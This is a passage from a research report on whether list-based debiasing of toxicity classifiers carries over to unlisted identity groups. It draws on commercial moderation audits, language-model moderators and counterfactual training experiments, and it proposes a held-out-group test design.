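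IRM's formula doesn't require a list, but Adragna and colleagues used human group labels to build its training environments. Such labels cost more than a list and can also omit groups. Adragna and colleagues suggest that communities on a site like Reddit could serve as natural environments, which would remove the need for group labels if the shortcut varies between communities. In Ramponi and Tonelli's data, "jews" was among the strongest predictors of hate on both Gab and Stormfront. If the association is about equally strong on both, IRM would not penalize a classifier trained on the two sites for relying on it.

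The experiment didn't test transfer between groups either, because the researchers set up a separate task for each group. EAR needs only labelled comments, a model that uses attention and a well-chosen α. Data filtering needs only the labels and a record of training, but the same kind of filter lowered false alarms in one study of the Founta tweets and raised them in another.

### Commercial moderation services

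Most websites buy a classifier instead of training one, and *Lost in Moderation*, the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, is the broadest independent test of these commercial classifiers. The auditors sent about five million queries to the five services, using four datasets: ToxiGen, Civil Comments, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), whose posts sometimes imply stereotypes rather than state them. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless texts flagged, then the percentage of hateful or toxic texts missed.

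| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2 / 51.9 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1 / 35.5 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4 / 63.9 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6 / 33.2 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
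| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

(OpenAI's 33.2% on ToxiGen doesn't fit the accuracy of 70.3% in the same table of the audit, which implies that the service missed about 54%.)

Perspective's AUC was 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, and that is about what Jigsaw itself reports. On HateXplain, it was only 70%.

The auditors compared eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim. They found that the services over-flagged harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and missed more of the abuse aimed at disabled, Asian and Latino people. LGBTQIA+ people were affected by both errors, because the services also missed much of the abuse against them that contained no slurs or group names.

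Google's service was the extreme case, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its false positive rate reached 99% for some groups, and was worst for disabled and Jewish people. This may be because some of Google's categories describe topics rather than harm, though the audit doesn't discuss this possibility. The audit's appendix lists "Religion & belief" and "Health" among the categories, and the auditors took the highest value among those they judged relevant. If those included these two, any sentence about Judaism or illness could be rated toxic.

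That would also explain a result the auditors found hard to reconcile with the others. Google's service did poorly on texts about Muslims, but its scores showed no large bias against them when the auditors replaced "muslim" with "christian" and similar words. A sentence about Christians is as much about religion as one about Muslims, so its religion score would stay high after the swap.

For these identity swaps, the auditors used 34 pairs of minority and majority terms in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. Different words for the same people had very different effects. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its majority counterpart, while the broader term "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. A fix that worked for one term could therefore have left much of the problem with the other.

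Terms for Latinos mostly scored lower than the majority terms. Hartmann and colleagues think the training data contain too few toxic examples about Latinos. The choice of comparison also matters, because a term can look favoured when its counterpart scores high. "Latino" was paired with "white man", and "white" doesn't have an especially low score. In the audit's illustration, "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33 across the services, compared with 0.25 for "straight" and 0.18 for "male".

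The audit was also limited by word lists. Its terms for disability were "disabled", "disability", "disabilities" and "handicapped", while the templates of Dixon and colleagues have only "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". The lists have no word in common, so the template test included no sentences about disability. HateXplain supplied only 31, too few to draw a conclusion about disabled people, and the services often missed abuse aimed at them.

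Two of the researchers also read 1,086 hateful texts that the services had missed. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of these errors involved implicit hate, 8% to 15% involved an unusual name for the target, and at most 3% involved spelling variations. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped push hateful texts below the threshold.

### What a secret training process can tell us

These error rates can help a site choose a service, but they provide little evidence about list-based debiasing. A classifier that was never debiased with a list shows how much bias ordinary training leaves, but we can't learn this from a classifier with undisclosed training, because its makers may have used a long list, a short one or none. If it does well on "Roma", a word that seems unlikely to be on a list, its makers could have had a private list that included the word. If it does badly on "gay", they may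 have tried a list without success or never tried one.

Hartmann and colleagues report that four of the five providers disclose nothing about their training algorithms or fairness evaluations. The fifth, Jigsaw, publishes the origin of its training data and some performance figures, and its researchers described how they debiased an early version of Perspective. The auditors sorted a sample of false alarms by cause. Neutral sentences flagged only for an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms in that sample, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services.

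This is weak evidence that debiasing on a list had a lasting effect on listed terms. Jigsaw has since changed both the model and the data, and the 6% is a share of Perspective's errors, not an error rate. "Gay" still contributed more than any other word to Perspective's false alarms on HateXplain.

No one will be able to repeat the comparison once Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026. One reason Jigsaw gives for the shutdown is that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool. It stopped taking requests for access in February and won't directly help users move to another system. Sites that relied on Perspective may well end up with a classifier whose training they know less about.

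### Language models as moderators

Many developers now ask a general language model whether a comment is hateful instead of training a classifier. On HateCheck, the four models that Wang and Song tested scored about 40 points higher than the BERT models of 2020. No list-based repair in this report produced as large an improvement. The overall score can still hide unequal treatment.

Wang and Song also counted how often changing only the group named in a hateful sentence changed a model's decision. This happened in 10.5% of the 325 hateful sentence frames for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' overall accuracy differs by little more than a point, with DeepSeek the highest and MiniMax, the most consistent across groups, the lowest.

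Most of the inconsistency concerned women. The excess of missed abuse against women was largest for Hy4, and was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. When these three models missed a hateful sentence about women, the reason they gave in 56% to 73% of cases was that it did not attack a group or was personal. For example, a model could treat "women like you" as an attack on one individual. The models gave such a reason in at most 7% of cases when they correctly classified the same sentences about other groups.

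One of the two BERT models of 2020 also did worst on women. The other did worst on disabled people but was weak on women too. Poor performance on women has therefore persisted through a complete change of technology. Omission from a list is unlikely to be the cause, since nearly every list includes women. The models may have learned from their training text that complaints about women are often about a particular woman. Wang and Song can't test this, because they sorted the reasons by searching for fixed phrases and had no access to the training data.

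Using a second model as a check would help less than one might hope, because the models often make the same errors. All four were wrong about the same text 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involve abuse of individuals, which the models tend to label hateful but HateCheck does not. Those disagreements reflect a different definition of hate speech more than a failure to understand the text.

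HateCheck covers only seven groups, all familiar from hate speech research. The largest recent test on less-studied groups is *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025). It compares seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. The University Network's *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study* reports that the test used 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups.

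The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports how moderation systems judged sentences that combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase. Some sentences also called for excluding or harming the group. The systems agreed more about groups defined by sexual orientation, race or gender than about those defined by education, interests or class. Their decisions on statements about Christians also varied widely. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to flag a sentence, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

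The systems agree more on race, gender and sexual orientation, as one would expect if developers had concentrated on the usual groups. But seven systems can agree and all be wrong. Many definitions of hate speech also leave out class and education, so the systems may disagree on these because their developers defined hate speech differently. And since the sentences contain hateful phrases, the test measures missed abuse more than false alarms about harmless mentions of a rare group.

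Two other studies point to gaps in the training data. *HateBench* (2025) notes that a detector may not cover a group such as refugees if the human-written hate speech it was trained on has no examples about them. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested open and proprietary language models as moderators and concluded that they struggle with underrepresented categories. Neither study compares models debiased with a list to models debiased without one.

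Reclaimed slurs are still a weak point. In Chance and Chang's 2026 study, eight systems' judgments of them differed from those of community members. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often language models used as moderators wrongly flag harmless text in African American English. The nearest evidence is the commercial audit, where dialect accounted for up to 7% of false alarms in two datasets, but that share doesn't show how likely a harmless post in the dialect is to be flagged. It is therefore unclear whether language models have reduced the bias that Sap and colleagues found in 2019.

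### Lists as reference works

Lists may also be useful alongside language models. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built vocabularies of 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek derogatory expressions from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Each entry describes the expression's offensive and harmless meanings. For instance, the Greek word for "sister" can also be an insult to gay men.

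When a text contains an expression from the vocabulary, a language model reads the entry for that expression and decides which meaning applies. In a separate check, a language model looks for attacks on a group without consulting the vocabulary. The system flags the text if either check finds hate speech. Liartis and colleagues used 1,600 labelled tweets to evaluate the system and report that it outperformed a language model alone, including when the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they included to test whether a large model already had the knowledge in the vocabulary.

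Unlike a debiasing list, the vocabulary contains insults rather than neutral names such as "Muslim", and it gives the model information when it reads a text instead of changing how it learns. Either check is enough to flag a text, so adding the vocabulary can catch abuse that the language model would miss, but it can't remove a false alarm that the model would raise by itself. The vocabulary doesn't help with expressions missing from it, although the second check can still catch them.

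## Do these fixes teach what toxicity is, or only silence listed words?

A list-based fix could reduce false alarms for two quite different reasons. On the concept hypothesis, it leads the classifier to judge comments more by what makes them toxic, such as an insult or a threat, so that identity terms in general matter less. On the silencing hypothesis, it stops the listed words from raising the score and leaves the rest of the classifier much as it was. Both hypotheses predict fewer false alarms for listed terms, but they differ on three other kinds of text:

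| Kind of text | Concept hypothesis | Silencing hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text with an unlisted identity term | False alarms fall, as they do for listed terms | False alarms remain, except for words that resemble listed ones |
| Abuse that depends on the group named | The classifier still catches it | The classifier misses more of it |
| Toxic text without swear words | The classifier catches more of it | No gain, and more misses where an identity term had been raising the score |

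Garg and colleagues give an example of the second kind. A harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic if "white" replaces "black". A classifier that has learned what toxicity is should score the two versions differently, but it can't do so if it ignores both words.

A network can learn something about toxicity and also learn to ignore the listed words. For unlisted terms, the original experiment on logit pairing suggests the second effect is larger, since the gap nearly disappeared for listed terms but shrank only a little for held-out ones.

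### Inside the repaired models

After training, Garg and colleagues compared the vectors of the identity terms using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average over pairs of identity terms was 0.25 without debiasing and 0.87 with the strongest logit pairing. The network had mostly moved the listed words together, as the tiny classifier with "gay", "straight" and "Sikh" could, so later layers receive nearly the same input whichever listed group a comment names.

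Logit pairing gives the listed terms similar scores, as does blindness, which replaces them all with one IDENTITY token, but the scores after logit pairing are much lower. An identity term on its own scored 0.12 on average after logit pairing, while the IDENTITY token scored 0.54. Logit pairing therefore removed most of the toxicity the classifier attached to the listed words, whereas blindness spread it among them.

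A classifier that had learned to judge the rest of the sentence would not need to merge these words, and would have a reason to keep them distinct, because some abuse depends on which group is named. The words merged even when the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, with an average similarity of 0.81. The vectors describe only the first layer of the network, so they show that silencing happened but can't rule out that the later layers also learned something useful.

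Jin and colleagues looked inside RoBERTa while they fine-tuned it on new data without further debiasing. They tracked φ, the importance of the listed words, and the size of its gradient:

‖∇φ‖, taken with respect to the model's weights

The gradient of a word's importance, φ, shows how easily training can change it. Moving the weights a distance of 0.01 in the steepest direction changes φ by about 0.02 if the gradient's size is 2, but by only about 0.002 if its size is 0.2. In the model that had gone through explanation regularisation, both φ and its gradient stayed small throughout the later training, which helps explain why some of the debiasing survived.

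The loss in explanation regularisation suggests how a model can reach this state. When training has converged, the gradients of its two parts cancel out:

∇L′ = −2α Σ φ(w) ∇φ(w)

L′ is the ordinary classification loss. If φ and ∇φ are both small, the right-hand side is close to zero, so training on the ordinary loss does almost nothing to restore the importance of the listed words. Jin and colleagues suggest that debiasing lasts when the first round of training ends at a point like this, where the two objectives agree.

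After the fixes, the listed words have little influence on the classifier's scores, and that influence is hard to restore. This fits the idea that the fixes only silence those words, but a classifier that relied on insults and threats would also give little importance to "Muslim" in a harmless comment. The measurement covers only listed words, so it doesn't show whether unlisted ones lost importance too.

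### Abuse that the repaired model misses

With the strongest logit pairing, Garg and colleagues' classifier newly missed 83 toxic comments. In 27 of them, the toxicity depended on which group was named. A classifier that had learned what toxicity is should still have caught most of those 27.

The other 56 are also hard for the concept hypothesis to explain. Their toxicity did not depend on the group, so a classifier could have recognised it from the rest of the comment. The original classifier may have caught some of them only because they contained an identity term. Suppose a mild insult gives a comment a raw score of −1 and "gay" adds 3. The total of 2 becomes a toxicity score of 0.88, and the classifier correctly flags the comment. If debiasing removes the 3 points for "gay", the toxicity score drops to 0.27 and the classifier misses the comment. Only 20 toxic comments went from missed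 to caught.

These counts depend on the threshold of 0.5. Debiasing lowers the scores of comments with listed terms, so some toxic ones would fall below a fixed threshold even if the classifier had become better at ranking those comments by toxicity. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and on the Wikipedia test set it was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, including no debiasing. This gives no sign that the classifier learned more about toxicity, but most comments in that test set name no group, so an improvement on the few that do would barely change the AUC.

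### Toxicity without swear words

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined how a debiased classifier uses negative language that contains no swearing. The classifier was one of the open-source Detoxify models, a RoBERTa model trained on Civil Comments. Its developer had debiased it using human labels, rather than a word list, to identify the groups mentioned in each comment. The training loss combined toxicity prediction with identity prediction and took account of AUC for texts about frequently mentioned groups, such as Muslims, Black people, and gay and lesbian people.

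The researchers wrote short sentences of the form "They are ___", with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They averaged RoBERTa's vectors for random samples of these sentences to get concept vectors v. For each of 1,000 random tweets, they then checked whether moving the tweet's vector r slightly in the direction of v would raise the raw toxicity score h:

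sensitivity = share of tweets for which ∇h(r) · v > 0

They also added the short sentences to tweets and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose.

| Word in "They are ___" | Sensitivity | Average rise in toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative adjective | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative adjective | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral adjective | 0 | 0.01 |
| Positive adjective | 0 | 0 |
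| Very positive adjective | 0 | −0.01 |
| Swear word | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The classifier responds to very negative adjectives almost as strongly as to swear words, so it has clearly learned more than a list of obscenities. Negative sentiment is a reasonable clue to toxicity, although a sentence such as "Muslims are grieving" is negative without being toxic.

The results changed when Nejadgholi and colleagues replaced "they" with the name of a group. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even positive adjectives moved the score towards toxic, so "Black people are wonderful" would tend to raise a conversation's toxicity score. For disabled people, the classifier erred in the other direction and did not respond even to very negative adjectives. Women were the only group for which the classifier showed the expected pattern for both toxicity and insults.

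This classifier uses one useful signal of toxicity, but the names of some groups outweigh it. The three groups with the most obvious problem all had labels in the training data, so debiasing had not fully removed the effect of even their names. However, the sensitivity score shows only the direction of an effect, not its size, so these sentences may not score high enough to be flagged.

The test also doesn't show where the classifier's response to negative adjectives came from. Nejadgholi and colleagues didn't test a version without debiasing, and the response could easily have come from ordinary training on toxic comments. In the commercial audit, which also lacked this comparison, Perspective missed about three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, where slurs are rare, but an otherwise identical version without debiasing might have done no better.

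### Edits that change the correct label

Identity swaps show a classifier which differences to ignore, while label-flipping edits are supposed to show it what makes a text toxic. Someone changes as little as possible to make a hateful text harmless, or a harmless one hateful, and adds both versions to the training data. Since the two texts share almost all their words, the classifier has to learn which difference changes the label.

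In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on edited texts helps classifiers handle harmless uses of identity terms. They trained BERT and logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a fixed weight for each word, to detect sexism and hate speech. They trained one version of each model on original texts only. For the other version, edited texts made up about half the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism, where the only available edits turned sexist texts into harmless ones.

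The first test used real posts from other datasets, all containing gendered words or other identity terms. The second was HateCheck, limited to texts about women for the sexism models. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result of training without edits, then with them. The share of abuse caught is 100% minus the published miss rate.

| Test | Model | Macro F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Abuse caught |
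|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts, sexism | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 36% → 67% |
| Real posts, sexism | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 19% → 29% | 29% → 44% |
| Real posts, hate speech | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 56% → 76% |
| Real posts, hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 12% → 31% | 7% → 47% |
| HateCheck, sexism | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 43% → 59% |
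| HateCheck, sexism | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 32% → 60% | 35% → 68% |
| HateCheck, hate speech | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 65% → 87% |
| HateCheck, hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 45% → 50% | 53% → 72% |

F1 improved in all eight comparisons, but false positives rose in seven. On real posts about women, BERT's false positive rate more than doubled. The method was meant to teach the concept of toxicity, and it made the classifiers much better at catching abuse, but it also worsened identity-term bias in most tests.

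Lowering a classifier's threshold also makes it catch more abuse and flag more harmless text, without teaching it anything, and this might account for much of the change for sexism. In HateCheck's texts about women, the share of abuse that BERT caught rose by 16 percentage points and the share of harmless texts it flagged rose by 17. The hate speech results on real posts look more like learning, because BERT caught 20 points more abuse while its false alarms rose by 7 points.

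What a classifier learns from an edited example depends on which words the edit changes. An edit can make a sexist sentence harmless by replacing the identity term, as in turning "Women are terrible drivers" into "Drunk people are terrible drivers", or by inserting "not" and leaving "women" in place. The first edit teaches the classifier that "women" makes the difference between sexist and harmless, the reverse of what an identity swap teaches. Sen and colleagues trained separate BERT models with each type of edit to detect sexism and hate speech. Edits to identity terms and other direct signs of sexism or hate led to the most false alarms on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing the two types reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

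The one exception in the table is BERT's result for hate speech on HateCheck, where both kinds of error fell sharply. Sen and colleagues read the examples that only the model trained without edits got wrong, and found kind statements about minorities such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". About 55% of the hate speech edits changed a word that expresses feeling. When an edit changes "hate" to "love" but keeps "Muslims", the label depends on the feeling and not on the group. Many HateCheck sentences test whether a model makes this distinction.

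This explanation is plausible but tentative, since it comes from reading examples rather than from retraining BERT without those edits. The logistic regression results add some support. The same edits raised that model's false positive rate from 45% to 50%, perhaps because it has a separate weight for every word and so cannot apply what it learned about "love" to "adore". BERT already represents the two words similarly. Real posts are rarely simple declarations of love or hate, which may be why BERT did not produce fewer false positives on them.

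### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A small model shows why both identity swaps and label-flipping edits can go wrong. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a similar model to study label-flipping edits, and this one is adapted from it. Suppose each comment has four numerical features, for insults, threats, a listed identity term and an unlisted one. Each feature averages +1 in toxic comments and −1 in harmless ones, with independent noise of variance 1. Insults and threats are real signs of toxicity, while the two identity terms are shortcuts that only correlate with it.

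A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If k features are informative and training minimises the squared error, each of them gets a weight of 1/(k + 1). With all four informative, that is 0.20 each. Swaps and edits change which features remain informative:

| Training data | Insults | Threats | Listed term | Unlisted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
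| Identity swaps of the listed term | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Label-flipping edits to insults and threats | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-flipping edits to insults only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-flipping edits to the listed term only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Identity swaps stop the classifier from using the listed term, and it compensates by relying more on everything else that predicts the label. That can include insults and threats, but also unlisted terms or features of a dialect. In the experiment by Chuang and colleagues, debiasing on a word list raised false alarms for African American English, which is what this mechanism would produce.

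The method is attractive because label-flipping edits to both genuine features, insults and threats, remove every shortcut without anyone having to list the shortcuts. But if the editors change only insults, threats stay the same in the edited copies while the label flips. Threats then look as irrelevant as the identity terms, and the classifier ignores them. The last row shows an extreme version of what may have happened when edits changed the gendered word.

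Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. In their setting, this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, though working through their printed definitions gives 50%. The general point holds either way. Real features overlap much more than these do, so the weights in the table illustrate a mechanism but do not predict the size of its effect.

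Experiments on other language tasks are consistent with the theory. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained with edits that inserted words scored 79.3% accuracy on new edits of that type but only 55.0% on edits involving negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Using more types of edits, with the total amount of data fixed, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

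The edits also made an existing shortcut worse. Sentences with "not" were already more likely to be labeled "contradiction", and the editors often inserted "not" to create a contradiction. On sentences where "not" did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training with ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) concludes that label-flipping edits were no better than a similar amount of new ordinary examples for the same task, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

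The features that remain after identity terms are swapped can be legitimate signals of toxicity. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (*Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, 2021) distinguish comments directed at a group from comments that only describe hostility towards it. "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" is directed, and annotators labelled it toxic. "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists" is descriptive and harmless, but Perspective classified both as toxic.

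If most comments about women are directed and most comments about men are descriptive, group and intent are correlated in the data. Balashankar and colleagues argue that pairing scores across groups may then also weaken the effect of intent, which should affect the score. Their method still pairs scores across groups but adds a term that pushes scores apart when the intent changes and the group stays the same. It also reweights the training examples to break the correlation. They used the method to fine-tune BERT on templates that varied both group and intent, and tested the result on Civil Comments.

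The fuller method, which also trains explicitly on intent, improved AUC on descriptive comments for most groups compared with pairing on groups alone. This suggests that pairing on groups alone had not fully taught BERT to tell an attack from a description of one. But the fuller method did worse on directed comments about women, LGBT people and disabled people, so training on intent didn't help everywhere. A separate model assigned the intent labels for this comparison, with 94.3% accuracy.

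Silencing still helped. Removing the pairing across groups lowered accuracy more than removing any other single part of the method.

### When ignoring the group makes a classifier more robust

A classifier can be useful on a new platform without having learned everything about toxicity, provided that it ignores whatever changes between platforms. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when this holds. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant if

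f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with attribute z and everything else unchanged. If z is the group a comment names, an identity swap is an attempt to write X(z′). They treat the fairness criterion of Garg and colleagues as equivalent to this one.

Invariance alone guarantees very little, because a classifier that gives every comment the same score satisfies it perfectly. The theorem therefore concerns the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data. Under certain conditions, that classifier also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on the new data. People assign toxicity labels after reading a comment, so the relevant version of the theorem is the one in which the text causes the label. It makes three main demands:

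- Toxic comments must be equally common in the training data and the new data.
- The link between group and toxicity may vary because of how people selected the comments, or because of some common cause, but not both. With a common cause, its effect on the label must simply add to the effect of the text.
- The link must be "purely spurious", meaning that without this accidental association, the parts of the text that the group doesn't affect would be enough to judge the label.

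Toxicity data tend to fail all three conditions. Toxic comments are more common on some platforms than on others. Selection and common causes probably occur together, because researchers select comments in different ways and users of different sites discuss different topics. The phrase "white power" breaks the last condition, because the word "power" alone is not enough to judge whether the phrase is toxic.

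A further theorem covers that last failure, where the group matters for the label. In that case, the best invariant classifier may discard information that would help on every platform, and it is no longer guaranteed to be the safest choice for an unknown platform. The 27 missed comments that depended on the group are examples of what such a classifier misses.

List-based debiasing is also designed for a weaker invariance than the theorem requires. A classifier may give equal scores to sentences with "Muslim" and "Christian" but still react to "mosque", "headscarf" or an unlisted name for the same group. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to a classifier that ignores only some signs of the group.

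Where the conditions roughly hold, invariance can help a lot. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether readers had found Amazon reviews helpful, using data in which they had artificially linked helpfulness to positive sentiment. When they reversed the link in the test data, uncorrected BERT did worse than chance. Penalizing differences between the scores of positive and negative reviews made accuracy much more stable, though slightly lower on data like the training data. But in a related task, a penalty that didn't match how the data arose made predictions more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

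### The case for partial learning

Some results look like partial learning of what toxicity is. In the replication by Zeng and colleagues, adding swaps to the training data narrowed the gap on held-out terms. A penalty on "woman" seemed to help with "girl" and "wife", and a list of five pronouns worked about as well as a much longer vocabulary. In the small linear model, even simply silencing the listed words raises the weight on insults and threats from 0.20 to 0.25. That could count as a first step, since a classifier shouldn't be expected to learn the whole concept at once.

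But the weight on the unlisted term rises by the same amount, so a harmless use of it still counts as much as an insult. Word similarity explains the spread from "woman" to "girl" more simply, because their vectors start close together. If the classifier had become better at judging context, it should also have improved when the list contained "Muslim" and "gay" but not "woman", but that noisy experiment showed no clear gain.

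The replication result is harder to dismiss and may reflect some real learning from context. But when "gay" was held out, debiasing did not help with "Some people are gay", so whatever the network learned was too weak to overcome its strong habit of treating that word as a sign of toxicity.

A classifier can reduce false alarms by flagging less of everything, so to show that it has learned what toxicity is, it should also catch at least as much abuse as before. BERT did both on the HateCheck test for hate speech, but its fix used label-flipping edits instead of a word list. Among list-based methods, the milder SOC penalty of Kennedy and colleagues comes closest, since it reduced false alarms on news articles and slightly improved F1 on Gab posts. All those articles contained a listed word, so the result can't show whether the classifier would treat unlisted groups any better.

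## What test would show that a fix transfers?

Researchers still don't know whether list-based debiasing transfers, largely because of how they have tested it. Most of the flaws in their tests are avoidable, but a convincing test must hold out whole groups and include more text about each group than current test sets contain.

### Flaws in the existing tests

Garg and colleagues drew their 12 held-out terms at random from 47 single words, some of which are near-synonyms. If such a split holds out "transgender", there is a 76% chance (35 in 46) that "trans" is on the debiasing list. If it holds out "gay", at least one of "homosexual", "lesbian", "queer", "lgbt" and "lgbtq" is almost certain to be on the list. An improvement for "gay" could then come from its similarity to a listed term, so it would be weak evidence that the fix helps with "Roma".

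Other studies, including those by Kennedy and colleagues and by Ramponi and Tonelli, use the same list for training and testing, so they can't show whether a fix works on other words.

Template sentences are short and simple, and *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* notes that they often look quite different from real comments. Their exact wording also affects the bias measured. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning. Across four language tasks, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. Those extremes came from tasks other than toxicity detection, but they are large compared with the 29% reduction that Dixon and colleagues measured on their templates.

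Test sets of real comments usually contain too few comments about each group. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested a small relative of BERT on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. Only 247 mentioned Muslims, 146 Black people, 129 gay or lesbian people and 83 Jewish people. Surana left out groups with fewer than 50 comments, such as Hindus and atheists, but these are the kinds of groups that short lists of identity terms omit.

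Toxic comments about each group were rarer still, and there were enough to calculate BNSP AUC only for white people, Christians, women and men. This metric is low when abuse of a group gets low scores. When Surana gave more weight to comments from rare groups in training, BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups, but BNSP AUC fell for those four. Subgroup AUC didn't change, so the classifier was no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about a group.

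Averages can also hide new false alarms. In the same experiment, the mean score for harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13 after the fix, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. These percentages are consistent with 1 comment before the fix and 19 after. A site that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would wrongly remove more of these comments after the fix.

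A lower false positive rate may also mean only that the classifier flags less of everything. The test set of Zhou and colleagues has 602 tweets with harmless identity terms, but this number includes toxic tweets. The published false positive rates fit a split of 293 non-toxic and 309 toxic tweets. With those counts, the F1 scores for the same tweets give a rough estimate of how much abuse each classifier missed:

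| Training data | Non-toxic tweets flagged | Toxic tweets missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10.2% | 11% |
| Hard tweets | 6.3% | 14% |
| Easy tweets | 5.9% | 19% |

Training on easy tweets gave the lowest false positive rate, but the classifier missed about two more toxic tweets for every false alarm it avoided.

Some of those "toxic" tweets may be harmless, and biased labels can make a biased classifier look accurate. Zhou and colleagues print three test tweets that they consider mislabelled. They suspect that annotators labelled one "toxic" because of the word "piss", although the writer is only complaining about being annoying. The classifier trained on easy tweets predicted all three labels, while the one trained on hard tweets predicted a different label each time, so the test counts three correct answers for the first and three errors for the second.

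### Holding out whole groups

A better test would hold out groups instead of words. If Muslims are a held-out group, the debiasing list can't contain "Muslim", "Muslims", "Islam", "mosque" or any misspelling of these. The words should stay in the training comments so that the classifier can still learn to associate them with toxicity, as it usually would. Some held-out groups also need to have a high false positive rate before debiasing, unlike "Christian" in the original experiment.

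Every group should take a turn at being held out. For example, researchers could divide the 24 groups labelled in Civil Comments into six sets of four, with closely related groups in the same set. They would then debias six classifiers, each on a list that leaves out one set. Every group would be held out once and listed five times, which allows a comparison within the same group:

transfer = (FPR without debiasing − FPR when held out) / (FPR without debiasing − FPR when listed)

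A value of 0 means that debiasing on other groups doesn't help this one, and 1 means that it helps as much as listing the group. If a group has a false positive rate of 18% without debiasing, 7% when listed and 15% when held out, the transfer is (18 − 15)/(18 − 7), or about 27%. The measure is useful only when listing the group clearly helps, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

Using five random seeds for each version would mean training 30 classifiers with debiasing and five without. That is practical for models the size of BERT, but large language models would require much more compute.

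The number of held-out groups matters as well as the number of texts. Thousands of comments about Muslims can show whether a fix helps Muslims, but not whether it helps unlisted groups in general. If a fix did nothing, each group's false positive rate would be about equally likely to rise or fall. The rates for five groups would then all change in the same direction 6.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. With six groups, the figure is 3.1%.

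To test a fix on a second platform, researchers would need to compare the same four kinds of classifier as Jin and colleagues: one trained only on the new platform, one transferred without debiasing, one debiased before transfer and one debiased directly on the new platform. They should choose settings such as penalty strength without looking at the test labels.

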